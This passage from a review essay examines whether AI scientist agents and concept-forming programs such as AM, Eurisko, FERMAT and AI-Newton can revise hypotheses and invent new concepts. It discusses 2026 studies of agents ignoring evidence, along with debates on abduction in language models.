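In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Four domains mostly required carrying out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required working out something hidden: a molecule's structure, the ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Each ran in two scaffolds, which are programs that call a model in a loop. In one, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text. The other scaffold uses a structured format for tool calls.

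The team then examined 626 traces, or full records of a run, all from ReAct because it makes the model write out its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace, then added links between them, for example from a result to the interpretation that used it. An update was a link from one hypothesis to a later revision of it. In one trace, an agent was identifying a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which contains signals from the molecule's hydrogen atoms:

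1. **Hypothesis:** the molecule is a certain isopropyl ester.
2. **Test:** the agent simulates the spectrum of that ester.
3. **Evidence:** one simulated signal comes from six hydrogens, but the matching signal in the real spectrum comes from three.
4. **Judgement:** the agent writes, "So this isn't isopropyl ester".
5. **Commitment:** the agent submits the isopropyl ester anyway, on the grounds that simulations can contain errors.

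Step 4 contradicts step 1, but no update follows, so this trace counts as an unresolved contradiction.

Across all the traces, 68% contained evidence that the agent did not take up, and 71% contained no update to any hypothesis. Only 26% contained a revision driven by refutation. The last two figures suggest that when agents did revise a hypothesis, evidence had nearly always prompted it. The models differed considerably:

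| Share of traces (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| No hypothesis ever updated | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revision driven by refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Unresolved contradiction | 23 | 24 | 8 |

### How much the percentages show

The 68% figure overstates the problem, because a trace counts if even one result goes unused, and every tool output is labelled as evidence, even a list of files. Longer runs therefore have more chances to fail. This probably helps explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer and the heaviest user of tools, did worst on this measure. The 71% figure is more relevant to concepts, but it also needs careful interpretation, because an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had nothing to revise.

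Using a language model as the annotator adds further uncertainty. It was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it saw only 20 messages at a time. If an agent used a result much later in the run, the result could look unused.

Three experts checked the labels in 25 of the traces and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.067. Kappa can be this low when nearly every answer is the same, and here the experts marked almost every label as correct. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore prefer an adjusted version, which came to 0.853. With two possible answers, this version equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of agreement, so it gives no information beyond the 92.6%. The experts rarely objected to a label, but these results don't show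 that they could agree on which labels were wrong.

The paper also reports inconsistent rates of refutation-driven revision. One passage in an appendix gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the detailed table gives 41% and 21%, which fit the headline figure of 26% much better.

Ríos-García and colleagues give no comparable percentages for human scientists. Chemists probably leave some readings unused too, and many human investigations end with the hypothesis they started with. The study therefore shows that these agents often failed to revise, but not that they failed more often than people do.

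In a separate experiment that did not depend on the labels, the team started some agents partway through an earlier failed run, as if its steps were their own. When agents inherited nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less in the molecule and ion tasks but was at least 40% in a machine-learning task. The agents seem to have had trouble abandoning a mistaken line of reasoning, although in the ion task the earlier steps had also used up some of a limited sample.

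### Deleting and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models by altering the data instead of interpreting the agents' reasoning. In one question, the agent had to choose which gene was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options were PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the agent received a file of each gene's activity in each cell. To find which answer the data supported, Zhang and Li subtracted each gene's average activity in all other cells from its average in endothelial cells. PECAM1 had the largest difference, which matched the official answer.

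They then made three altered versions of the file:

- **Intact:** they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples. The data still supported PECAM1.
- **Withdrawn:** they deleted PECAM1, so the data could no longer settle the question.
- **Reversed:** they swapped the values for PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data supported PAX7.

Six agents made 16 runs in total with each version. All 16 gave PECAM1 for the original and intact files, and all 16 still gave it after the gene was deleted. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it as "the only option left". Only the three runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that the data could not determine the answer. After the swap, five runs changed to PAX7 and 11 kept PECAM1.

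The pattern was similar across all 18 questions of this kind. The three Claude models that Zhang and Li ran most often were correct 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. When the evidence was missing, they said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but they still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

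The multiple-choice format partly explains why agents that noticed the missing gene did not act on it, since they still had to pick an option. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude models chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never with the original data.

The format can't explain why some runs didn't follow the reversed data, because the correct response was on the list. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but recognising the genes made them less likely to follow the evidence. In PhysGym, by contrast, hiding variable names made problems much harder. Familiar names seem to help an agent when its background knowledge applies and hinder it when the data contradict that knowledge.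 This matters for concept revision because anyone revising an established concept has to go against what its name suggests.

### When keeping the old answer is sound

A scientist should not drop a well-supported belief because of one strange dataset. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, makes this precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

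Suppose a biologist is 99% sure that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, or odds of 99 to 1. A result that is ten times more likely if she is wrong than if she is right reduces the odds to 9.9 to 1, or about 91%. She should become less confident but give the same answer.

Some of the agents that kept their answers were right about the data. Zhang and Li moved the activity of the gene RHO from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells, and Claude Sonnet 5 correctly concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated". Similarly, the hamstring question asks which marker researchers used, and altering a file afterwards does not change that.

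Zhang and Li accept that distrusting surprising data can be good practice, but argue that the agents did so only when the data contradicted the expected answer. In most runs that kept the original answer, the agents never mentioned a conflict. They had little reason to distrust reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells, but followed these only slightly more often, in 67% of runs. However, agents claimed that the data fully supported the original answer in only 13% of the runs that kept it after a reversal, so many seem to have noticed that something was wrong.

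For concept revision, it matters more that an agent records the conflict than that it changes its answer. Astronomers kept Newton's law when Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but they published the discrepancy, and Einstein later used it to check his new theory. If an agent keeps its answer without mentioning the conflict, later researchers have no record of it to use. Neither study could test whether repeated conflicts eventually change an agent's conclusions, because the agents in both started each task with no memory of earlier ones.

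### Asking for a probability

Agents respond more readily when someone shows them evidence and asks how likely a hypothesis is. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models claims such as "this drug reduces the activity of this gene in this type of cancer cell". They then showed the models up to 16 related results, one at a time, and asked for a new probability after each. On average, all the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, raised their probabilities after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones.

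The changes were too large, however. Igoe and colleagues measured each change as

*w* = log(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)) − log(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities before and after a result. They compared *w* with how much the odds that the claim was true really differed after such changes. A slope of 1 would mean that the changes were the right size on average, and a lower slope means overreaction. All the models they tested had slopes below 1. The probabilities from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also not significantly more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

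The overreaction here is compatible with the underreaction in Zhang and Li's study, because a model that has to state a probability must respond to the result, and it probably remembers less about an obscure drug effect than about a textbook marker gene. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models calculate exact updated probabilities when the problem determines the correct answer, and suggests that special software for updating beliefs may now be unnecessary. Igoe's results suggest that judging how much a real experiment should count is harder.

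### Making agents record their beliefs

Software of this kind can still make an agent's reasoning easier to check. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives an agent a permanent register of its hypotheses:

1. The agent enters a hypothesis, the probability that it is true and a reason for that probability.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result to the hypothesis.
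3. For a calculation or analysis, it must certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the software stores the result but keeps the probability unchanged.
4. If the result passes, the agent states a new probability and explains it.
5. It can declare the hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can also shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further.

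The agent can refine a hypothesis or merge several, but only after it has tested them or reached a verdict.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried this with GPT-5.5 on questions about crystals. One question was which of seven structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favours for each compound in a family, and why. For comparison, they gave the same question and computing tools to an agent that planned its work but had no register. Each agent ran three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the register updated a belief after 78% of its evidence steps.

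Much of this difference follows from the design. The comparison counted an update when an agent attached evidence that changed a probability, and only one agent had a tool for this. The planning agent may have revised its views without recording the change. The comparison also covered only the steps the agents took, so it does not show that the register led to better conclusions.

The register did document some real changes of direction. In one task, a textbook explanation based on the metals' electrons fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The agent's refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and the agent then looked for another explanation.

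Every hypothesis that the agent initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested them severely enough. Merged hypotheses started at an average of 0.81, already above the threshold for support, and the agent also certified its own evidence. The lack of change in its strongest beliefs is a significant weakness for concept revision, because established concepts usually rest on the beliefs people are most sure of.

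The protocol also left the framing fixed. The prompt set the research question, and the agent's final rules used standard chemical terms such as "charge contrast" and "lone pair", which puts them at step 2 on the five-step scale. An agent could use a new term in a hypothesis, but it had no way to record in the protocol that a term, rather than a claim, was faulty. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes a system that goes somewhat further by revising the structure of a causal model after experiments. This changes which variables affect which, rather than only adjusting a probability, but it is still step 2 if the variables keep their meanings.

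### What good belief revision would leave open

Even perfect belief revision would not amount to concept revision. For a list of competing hypotheses *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, Bayes' rule gives each one the probability

P(*H*ᵢ | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*ᵢ)P(*H*ᵢ) / Σⱼ P(*E* | *H*ⱼ)P(*H*ⱼ),

where *E* is the evidence and the sum runs over the whole list. The rule moves probability between hypotheses already on the list but cannot add one. An ideal updater whose list contained only phlogiston theories might have explained why heated metals gain weight by concluding that the phlogiston they lose has negative weight, as some chemists did propose. It would not have arrived at oxygen, however carefully it weighed the evidence.

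Poor belief revision is more informative than good belief revision about whether an agent can revise its concepts. An agent that dismisses results contradicting its hypotheses is less likely to discover that its concepts are at fault. Responding correctly to every result removes this obstacle, but the agent still needs a way to form new concepts.

An agent that handles experimental evidence badly might still be able to introduce new concepts, because some new concepts do not begin with a failed prediction. Mathematicians, for example, often introduce a definition because it simplifies a proof or brings several known results under one idea.

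## New definitions in mathematics and in law-discovery programs

Some programs are built to form new concepts. They start with a few definitions, combine them into new ones, and use those to build more. Most of these programs also contain far less knowledge than a language model. A program that was never given a number theory textbook cannot copy the definition of a prime number from one, so if it produces the definition, it must have built it from the parts and rules its designers supplied. It is hard to tell how much of the concept those parts and rules already contained.

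### From sets to prime numbers

The first well-known program of this kind was AM, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented in 1976. It began with elementary concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to examine, what to define and what to treat as interesting. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains how it got from there to number theory:

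1. Lenat gave AM a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether two lists have the same length. A heuristic then looked for a function *f* that would connect the tests, so that *x* and *y* have the same length exactly when *f*(*x*) equals *f*(*y*). The function it found replaces every item in a list with the symbol T, which turns any list of three things into T, T, T. These lists of Ts behave like whole numbers, and AM went on to define addition and multiplication for them.
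2. AM found that some factorisations of numbers, but not most, were pairs. Another heuristic told it to define a new concept whenever some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. Following this up led AM to the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.
3. AM restricted addition to primes and compared the results with the even numbers. It then proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

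AM defined about 200 new concepts. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat, who wrote the program, judged about 130 of them reasonable to have explored, including about two dozen that were significant. He called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". One of these was an operation that helped nobody predict or explain anything. It checked whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into a third.

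AM's most interesting concept was one that Lenat himself had not known. If *d*(*n*) is the number of divisors of *n*, AM singled out every *n* for which

*d*(*m*) < *d*(*n*) for all *m* < *n*.

Lenat's program AM studied numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. In a draft passage, Lenat recalls that he disliked AM spending so much time on these numbers, because he was sure that primes were far more valuable. But AM found a regularity in how they factor into primes, and Lenat developed a small theory about them. It later turned out that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity.

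AM had therefore rediscovered a known concept. This is still better evidence of concept formation than a similar rediscovery by a language model, whose training text may include Ramanujan's work. Lenat did not know the concept, so he could not have deliberately steered AM towards it, although the heuristics he took from mathematicians may have made it easier to reach.

### What LISP and Lenat contributed

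In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program AM as an example of one that performed impressively but whose techniques were obscure.

AM succeeded partly because of its programming language. It stored each concept as a short piece of LISP code and formed new concepts by making small changes to the code. For example, a LISP test for equal lists checks that the first items match and then repeats the check on the rest. Removing the comparison of items leaves a test of whether both lists run out at the same time, which is the concept of equal length. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, concluded that AM had succeeded because LISP and mathematics are so closely related that small changes to code often produce good mathematics. When he applied the same kinds of changes to heuristics, they almost always produced useless rules. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, asked "where the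 meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover.

Haase attributes part of AM's discovery of numbers to Lenat. AM produced a special kind of list, made up only of Ts, but Lenat named these lists "Numbers" and understood each one as standing for everything that lists of a given length have in common. Haase also found that the heuristic behind this step worked only once, because it could recognise only a few simple changes to lists and a list of Ts had no internal structure left for it to work on. He argues that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use its new concepts to form more. His own program, Cyrano, represented "five" as the class of all lists with five items, so that it could later sort such classes into further classes. In 1987 he expected Cyrano to do this further sorting but did not report that it had.

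The objection about the name seems the weaker of the two. AM defined addition, multiplication and primes using its lists of Ts, and those definitions would have worked under any name. The objection that AM could not repeat the step is stronger, because that inability helps explain why AM advanced only a few levels beyond its starting concepts.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also create and change heuristics. He wrote a new language for it in which small changes to a rule usually produced another meaningful rule. In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand in 500 hours. About 200 of these proved interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics.

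Eurisko's most famous success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships under long, detailed rules. Most entrants in a 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, and it won. Eurisko had drawn a general rule from its simulated battles, that the best design usually stops just short of an extreme. This rule still helped in 1982, after the organisers had changed the game to stop such fleets. But the rule is a hypothesis stated in ordinary terms, at step 2 on the five-step scale. Lenat also went through Eurisko's output about every 12 hours of running time, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

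### A learned score for interesting concepts

In later work, programs have taken over some of this selection. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, built an environment called FERMAT in which developing a theory is a sequence of actions. FERMAT keeps a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems so far, showing which ones went into making which others. At each point, a program can:

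- define something by applying one of nine rules to existing definitions;
- conjecture something, for example that one definition implies another or that nothing satisfies a certain definition;
- try to prove or disprove a conjecture with an automatic theorem prover.

Even with only zero, equality and the operation "add one" to start from, these rules can produce a fair amount of arithmetic:

1. Repeating "add one" *n* times turns *x* into *x* + *n*, which defines addition.
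2. Repeating addition defines multiplication.
3. A rule that introduces "there exists" turns multiplication into divisibility: *x* divides *y* if there exists a *z* such that *y* = *x* × *z*.
4. A counting rule then gives τ(*n*), the number of divisors of *n*. This is the same function that AM used.

Programs running in FERMAT found all four of these concepts. When they started with multiplication and divisibility, they also found the primes, which the rules can express as τ(*n*) = 2.

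The rules also generate huge numbers of pointless definitions, so a program needs some way to tell which ones are worth developing. Earlier researchers wrote scores for this by hand. One of these, comprehensibility, is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to construct the concept. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead used a method called EvoAbstract to learn a score:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes short programs that score a concept from features such as its examples and the rules that produced it.
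2. Each scoring program guides exploration in FERMAT. Its own grade is the average number of items it finds from a fixed list. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook.
3. GPT-4o-mini sees some of the best scoring programs and writes new ones based on them.
4. Every eight rounds, it also picks out useful pieces of code and puts them in a library for later programs to use.

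An earlier method, FunSearch, works similarly but has no library. The table shows the average number of listed items that programs found in 60-second sessions. The last column is for a 27-element number system called a finite field, which had its own list of 67 items.

| Score that guided the search | From zero and "add one" | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
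| Comprehensibility, the best hand-coded score | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o, without evolution | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Starting from basic arithmetic, the program found almost three times as many items with the learned scores as with the best hand-coded one. EvoAbstract's library made no clear difference, because FunSearch did better from the other two starting points and EvoAbstract's lead in arithmetic is small compared with its standard deviation of 10.50 across four runs.

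Tsoukalas and colleagues also selected the scoring programs for finding items on the same lists that they used to compare the methods. "Interesting" therefore means roughly "likely to lead to something in this textbook". A valuable concept that no mathematician had thought of would get no credit. GPT-4o-mini was presumably trained on a good deal of number theory, so its scores may also favour the kinds of definition that textbooks contain. The definitions still came from FERMAT's rules, but people wrote those rules, and Tsoukalas and colleagues describe getting a program to create new rules as an open problem.

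FERMAT meets Haase's requirement, because its rules can work on definitions they produced earlier. But by the time a program discovers the primes, the graph is usually so large that the program seldom finds anything valuable to do with them. The learned scores also gave too much weight to equality, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

### Mass and energy from moving balls

A similar approach can work in physics, with laws that fit the data in place of theorems. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave a program 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. The program received positions, times and spring lengths, with some random noise, but no values for mass, force or energy. In each trial, it chose an experiment and a few concepts, then searched for simple formulas whose value stayed constant or equalled zero. If a quantity stayed constant, the program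 could store it as a new concept and use it in later trials.

It defined velocity as the rate of change of position. To define the mass of a ball, it hung the ball from a standard spring and used how far the spring stretched, *L* − *L*₀. It stored the experiment with the formula so it could measure the mass of any other ball in the same way.

Energy took several steps. When balls collide elastically, the total of *mv*² (mass times speed squared) is the same before and after, so the program proposed this as a general law. The law failed once a spring was involved. The program then searched for a simple term that would restore it, and arrived at the equivalent of

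Σ *mv*² + *k*(*L* − *L*₀)² = constant,

where *k* is the stiffness of the spring. This is the usual law of conservation of energy for such a system, apart from a factor of 2. Further terms covered gravity near the Earth's surface and between celestial bodies. On average, a run of up to 1,200 trials produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law.

When the original law failed, AI-Newton could introduce a new quantity to repair it, whereas an ideal user of Bayes' rule would only have become less confident in the law. Physicists extended the concept of energy in a similar way, adding new forms where the known ones did not balance.

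The claim in the paper's subtitle that AI-Newton works "without prior physical knowledge" is true only in a narrow sense. Its designers told it which objects were balls and which were springs, what it could observe about each, and which mathematical operations to use. They also supplied templates for concepts. One template, which mass fits exactly, is for a fixed property of an object that the program measures in a standard experiment, using a reference object if necessary. The rule that a conserved quantity may be a useful concept likewise gave the program much of the idea of energy. As with STAHLp and oxygen, the designers already knew the concepts to be found and built in forms that suited them.

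However, Fang and colleagues report that the program still found the important laws after they removed some experiments at random, so it did not depend on one especially helpful experiment. It also found a second way to define mass, from how fast a ball on a spring oscillates. Physicists call this inertial mass, and they call the property that stretches a hanging spring gravitational mass. AI-Newton found that the two always gave equivalent values and kept only one of them. This was sensible, but it discarded a clue that the concept of mass might need revision. Einstein saw the same agreement as something to explain, and it helped lead him to general relativity.

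The five-step scale compares concepts with a field's published vocabulary, so primes, divisibility and energy count as rediscoveries. They would be new concepts, at step 4, if compared only with what the programs started with. A machine can clearly build a useful concept that was missing from its vocabulary, but these programs have done so with rules that people designed and in areas that people already understood well.

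### Frontier models and research mathematics

Frontier language models have a better chance of producing a concept that is new to mathematics, because they start with much of what mathematicians have published. But most of the best-known results from systems based on these models answer existing questions. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, describes the headline results of FunSearch and of AlphaEvolve, a later system of the same kind, as almost all "existential", meaning that the task is to find an object of a specified type, such as a faster way to multiply matrices or an arrangement in which more spheres touch a central one.

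Gangloff contrasts this with the work of Évariste Galois. By 1824, Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Some of these equations can be solved this way, but nobody could say which. Galois associated each equation with a group, a set of ways to rearrange its solutions, and showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved this way. A longer list of solvable equations would not have supplied the concept of a group. Gangloff suspects that current models cannot invent concepts like this because they recombine existing ideas, but he presents this as a conjecture based on their results so far.

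Kulkarni (2026) built Algorithmist, a system whose instructions explicitly include searching for better concepts (*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*). Some of its agents do research and others review it. One agent's job is to look for new ways to formulate a problem and to identify the right abstractions, and another checks whether the results are new. None of the stages that Tie and colleagues found in AI scientists was specifically for finding better concepts.

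Kulkarni tested Algorithmist on problems in computer science, such as how to publish as many items as possible from many people's private lists without revealing too much about any one person. Its results included:

- A counterexample with only three items to a proof published in 2020. An audit of the corresponding program then showed that it did not protect privacy as well as claimed.
- A method for extracting common phrases from private text. It combines two techniques, one for pruning candidates and one for setting thresholds, and its results were 5–84% better than the standard method's on four datasets.
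- A general way to turn any private method for choosing distinct cluster centres into a private method whose clusters people can easily interpret.

The last of these comes closest to a new concept, because it identifies a class of methods and proves something about all of them. But "private", "distinct" and "cluster centre" already had clear meanings, and the result combines them. The counterexample is valuable because Algorithmist found a conflict in accepted work. All three seem to be at step 2. Kulkarni acknowledges that another of the clustering results may follow from a paper published in 2023. The proofs are in ordinary mathematical language and Algorithmist's reviewers are language models, so the results still depend on expert review, except for the counterexample, which is small enough to check by hand.

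Kulkarni contrasts Algorithmist with systems that write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that a definition was worth introducing. It could still help people look for new concepts. Every definition in a Lean proof must be explicit, so a program can list those missing from existing libraries and find which proofs rely on them. A definition that shortened several unrelated proofs would be a promising candidate for step 4. Experts would then have to check whether mathematicians already knew it under another name.

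### Scoring a definition by its theorems

Mathematics is a favourable field for concept formation because a definition says exactly which cases it covers, and proofs can establish what follows from it. Gangloff considers a procedure that proposes a definition and scores it by how many theorems it yields and how well it connects them. Entropy shows how informative such a score can be. In the late 1950s, Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted this concept from physics to compare random processes. For endless rolls of a die whose sides have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

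*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A fair four-sided die and a loaded five-sided die with one side of probability 1/2 and four of probability 1/8 both have an entropy of 2 bits. In 1970, Donald Ornstein proved that repeated rolls of any two dice, fair or loaded, are processes with the same underlying structure exactly when the dice have equal entropy, so the definition of entropy was enough to classify all such processes.

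But Ornstein's proof came more than ten years after the definition, and mathematicians were still extending the concept in 2010. A score based on the first few theorems could have missed most of the concept's value. Counting theorems is also easy to exploit. AM kept combining the empty set with other concepts and finding that the result was empty, which can produce any number of true statements. Gangloff cites the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that AI in mathematics is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

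Gangloff mainly objects that a score can only be used to judge candidates that someone has already proposed. Before anyone could compare definitions of computation, Alan Turing had to see that mathematics could describe a clerk following written rules. FERMAT's rules and AI-Newton's templates determine in advance what kind of concept each system looks for.

Outside mathematics, successful predictions can partly take the place of theorems. AI-Newton could check a proposed law against many experiments because simulations are easy to run and because Fang and colleagues knew that the data followed Newton's laws. Testing a new disease classification takes much longer and also requires a reliable way to tell which patients belong in each class.

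The wording of empirical concepts is another obstacle. Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, wrote formal rules for splitting a concept, changing it or carrying over its properties, and used them to simulate Einstein's route to the idea that time is relative. They note that the terms of theoretical physics are much easier to formalise than everyday ones such as "toy" or "dog". Because they worked from the historical record of Einstein's reasoning, their simulation shows that rules can describe such a change after it has happened, which is easier than finding a new one.

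Even with excellent data, predictive accuracy may not determine which definition to adopt. In 2006, astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. They could calculate Pluto's orbit equally well before and after the vote, so a program that scored definitions by how well they predicted orbits would have given the old and new definitions the same score.

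## Whether the limit lies in language models or in how they are used

Programs designed to build concepts, such as AI-Newton, can do so, but AI scientists based on language models have produced almost nothing above step 2 on the five-step scale. Language models may lack an ability that concept revision requires, or they may have it but still be too weak at it. Or people may build, instruct and reward the systems in ways that discourage concept revision.

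Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If language models lack an ability needed to revise concepts, then a new prompt, reward, surrounding software or bigger model of the same kind should not help. If current models are too weak, newer ones should do better under the same conditions. If the problem is how people use them, the same model should do better when people let it change the question and reward it for making good changes.

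### Einstein's lift

The best-known argument that an ability is missing comes from a researcher at Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*. He starts from a diagram that Albert Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In it, a scientist jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms and then deduces their consequences. To say what kind of reasoning makes the jump, Zahavy borrows a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction starts with a surprising fact and proposes something that would explain it. The argument then runs as follows:

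1. Induction could not have led Einstein to general relativity. A system that learns from data improves by reducing its errors, and Newton's law of gravity made hardly any. Astronomers blamed the one known exception, Mercury's orbit, on the undiscovered planet Vulcan.
2. Deduction could not have done it either, because it needs axioms to start from. A current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations. But noticing a conflict does not settle which axiom should replace the old one.
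3. The crucial axiom was the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and Einstein reached it by abduction. He imagined a physicist in a closed box, like a lift, accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that the two situations were the same phenomenon.
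4. He did this by imagining what the physicist would feel. Einstein said that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking.
5. Language models have symbols but no physical experience to connect them to, so they cannot make this jump.

Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a simulated environment in which an AI system can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable to see what happens. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences.

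Step 1 is true of a program that fits planetary orbits. But language models learn from text, and the physics texts of the time contained a clue that was not an error. In Newton's theory, an object in a gravitational field of strength *g* accelerates at

*a* = (*m*g / *m*i) *g*,

where *m*g is its gravitational mass and *m*i its inertial mass. Everything falls at the same rate only if these two masses are always in proportion. Experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory gave no reason for it. A program that only reduces prediction errors would pass over the coincidence, as AI-Newton did. A program with the task of finding unexplained coincidences might not. Step 1 therefore counts against certain objectives at least as much as it counts against language models.

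Step 4 is also open to doubt, because working out what happens in the box requires no sensation. If the box accelerates at rate *a*, then after time *t* its floor has moved ½*at*² closer to every released object, whatever the object's mass. A language model can do that calculation. Einstein's leap was to treat the result as real gravity. Having felt gravity may well have helped him do so, but it is hard to see why it would be necessary.

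Zahavy accepts that ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of grids, require an abductive leap. Recent models score very highly on the first version of these puzzles, though practice on similar ones may explain part of their success. By his own standard, then, language models now make some abductive leaps, and his argument depends on the claim that the important leaps require simulated physical experience.

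### Whether the leap needs a body

Zheng-Xin replied in a blog post that Einstein's route was not the only one. As Balani and Panda (2026) recount in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, he pointed to the physicist Richard Feynman, who later started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle called the graviton, and reached Einstein's equations by largely deductive steps. So the equations can be reached without imagining a lift. Feynman's derivation is weaker evidence that a machine could discover them, because he already knew which equations he was looking for, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1915.

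Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, accepts that bodily experience can lead to new hypotheses but denies that new hypotheses always require it. He argues that an inference needs a representation that makes the relevant structure easy to find. A contour map, for instance, shows where a hill is steep to someone who has never climbed it. People with bodies invented contour maps, but using one doesn't require a body. If Zahavy means only that concepts come from people with bodies, Farmer sees nothing left to dispute, since language models already train on what those people wrote.

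Farmer limits his claim to identity abduction, which means proposing that two separately developed structures are the same. The proposal must state which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. This mapping must not come from the prompt, and it must have a consequence that someone can check afterwards. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an example, since it identifies inertial with gravitational mass.

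His one example dates from July 2026. Claude Fable 5 received a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the permanent shift that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind, and an instruction to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for ideas. It noticed that one panel of the figure followed the same drawing convention as maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in front of them. It then proposed that both fields use the same mathematical structure. In both, the strength of a pattern on the sphere depends on its fineness ℓ through the factor

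(ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2),

apart from a constant. The factor is zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so both methods lose the same two coarsest patterns.

The result is attractive, but Farmer cautions that a person supplied the strategy of looking for similar images, that the checks took place in the same workflow that produced the idea, and that nobody has independently reproduced them. He also does not know whether the connection is new. The connection seems to be at step 2, because each field kept its own concepts. It could become a case of coalescence, Thagard's term for uniting two kinds under a broader one, if physicists began to treat both as examples of one thing and learned something from it.

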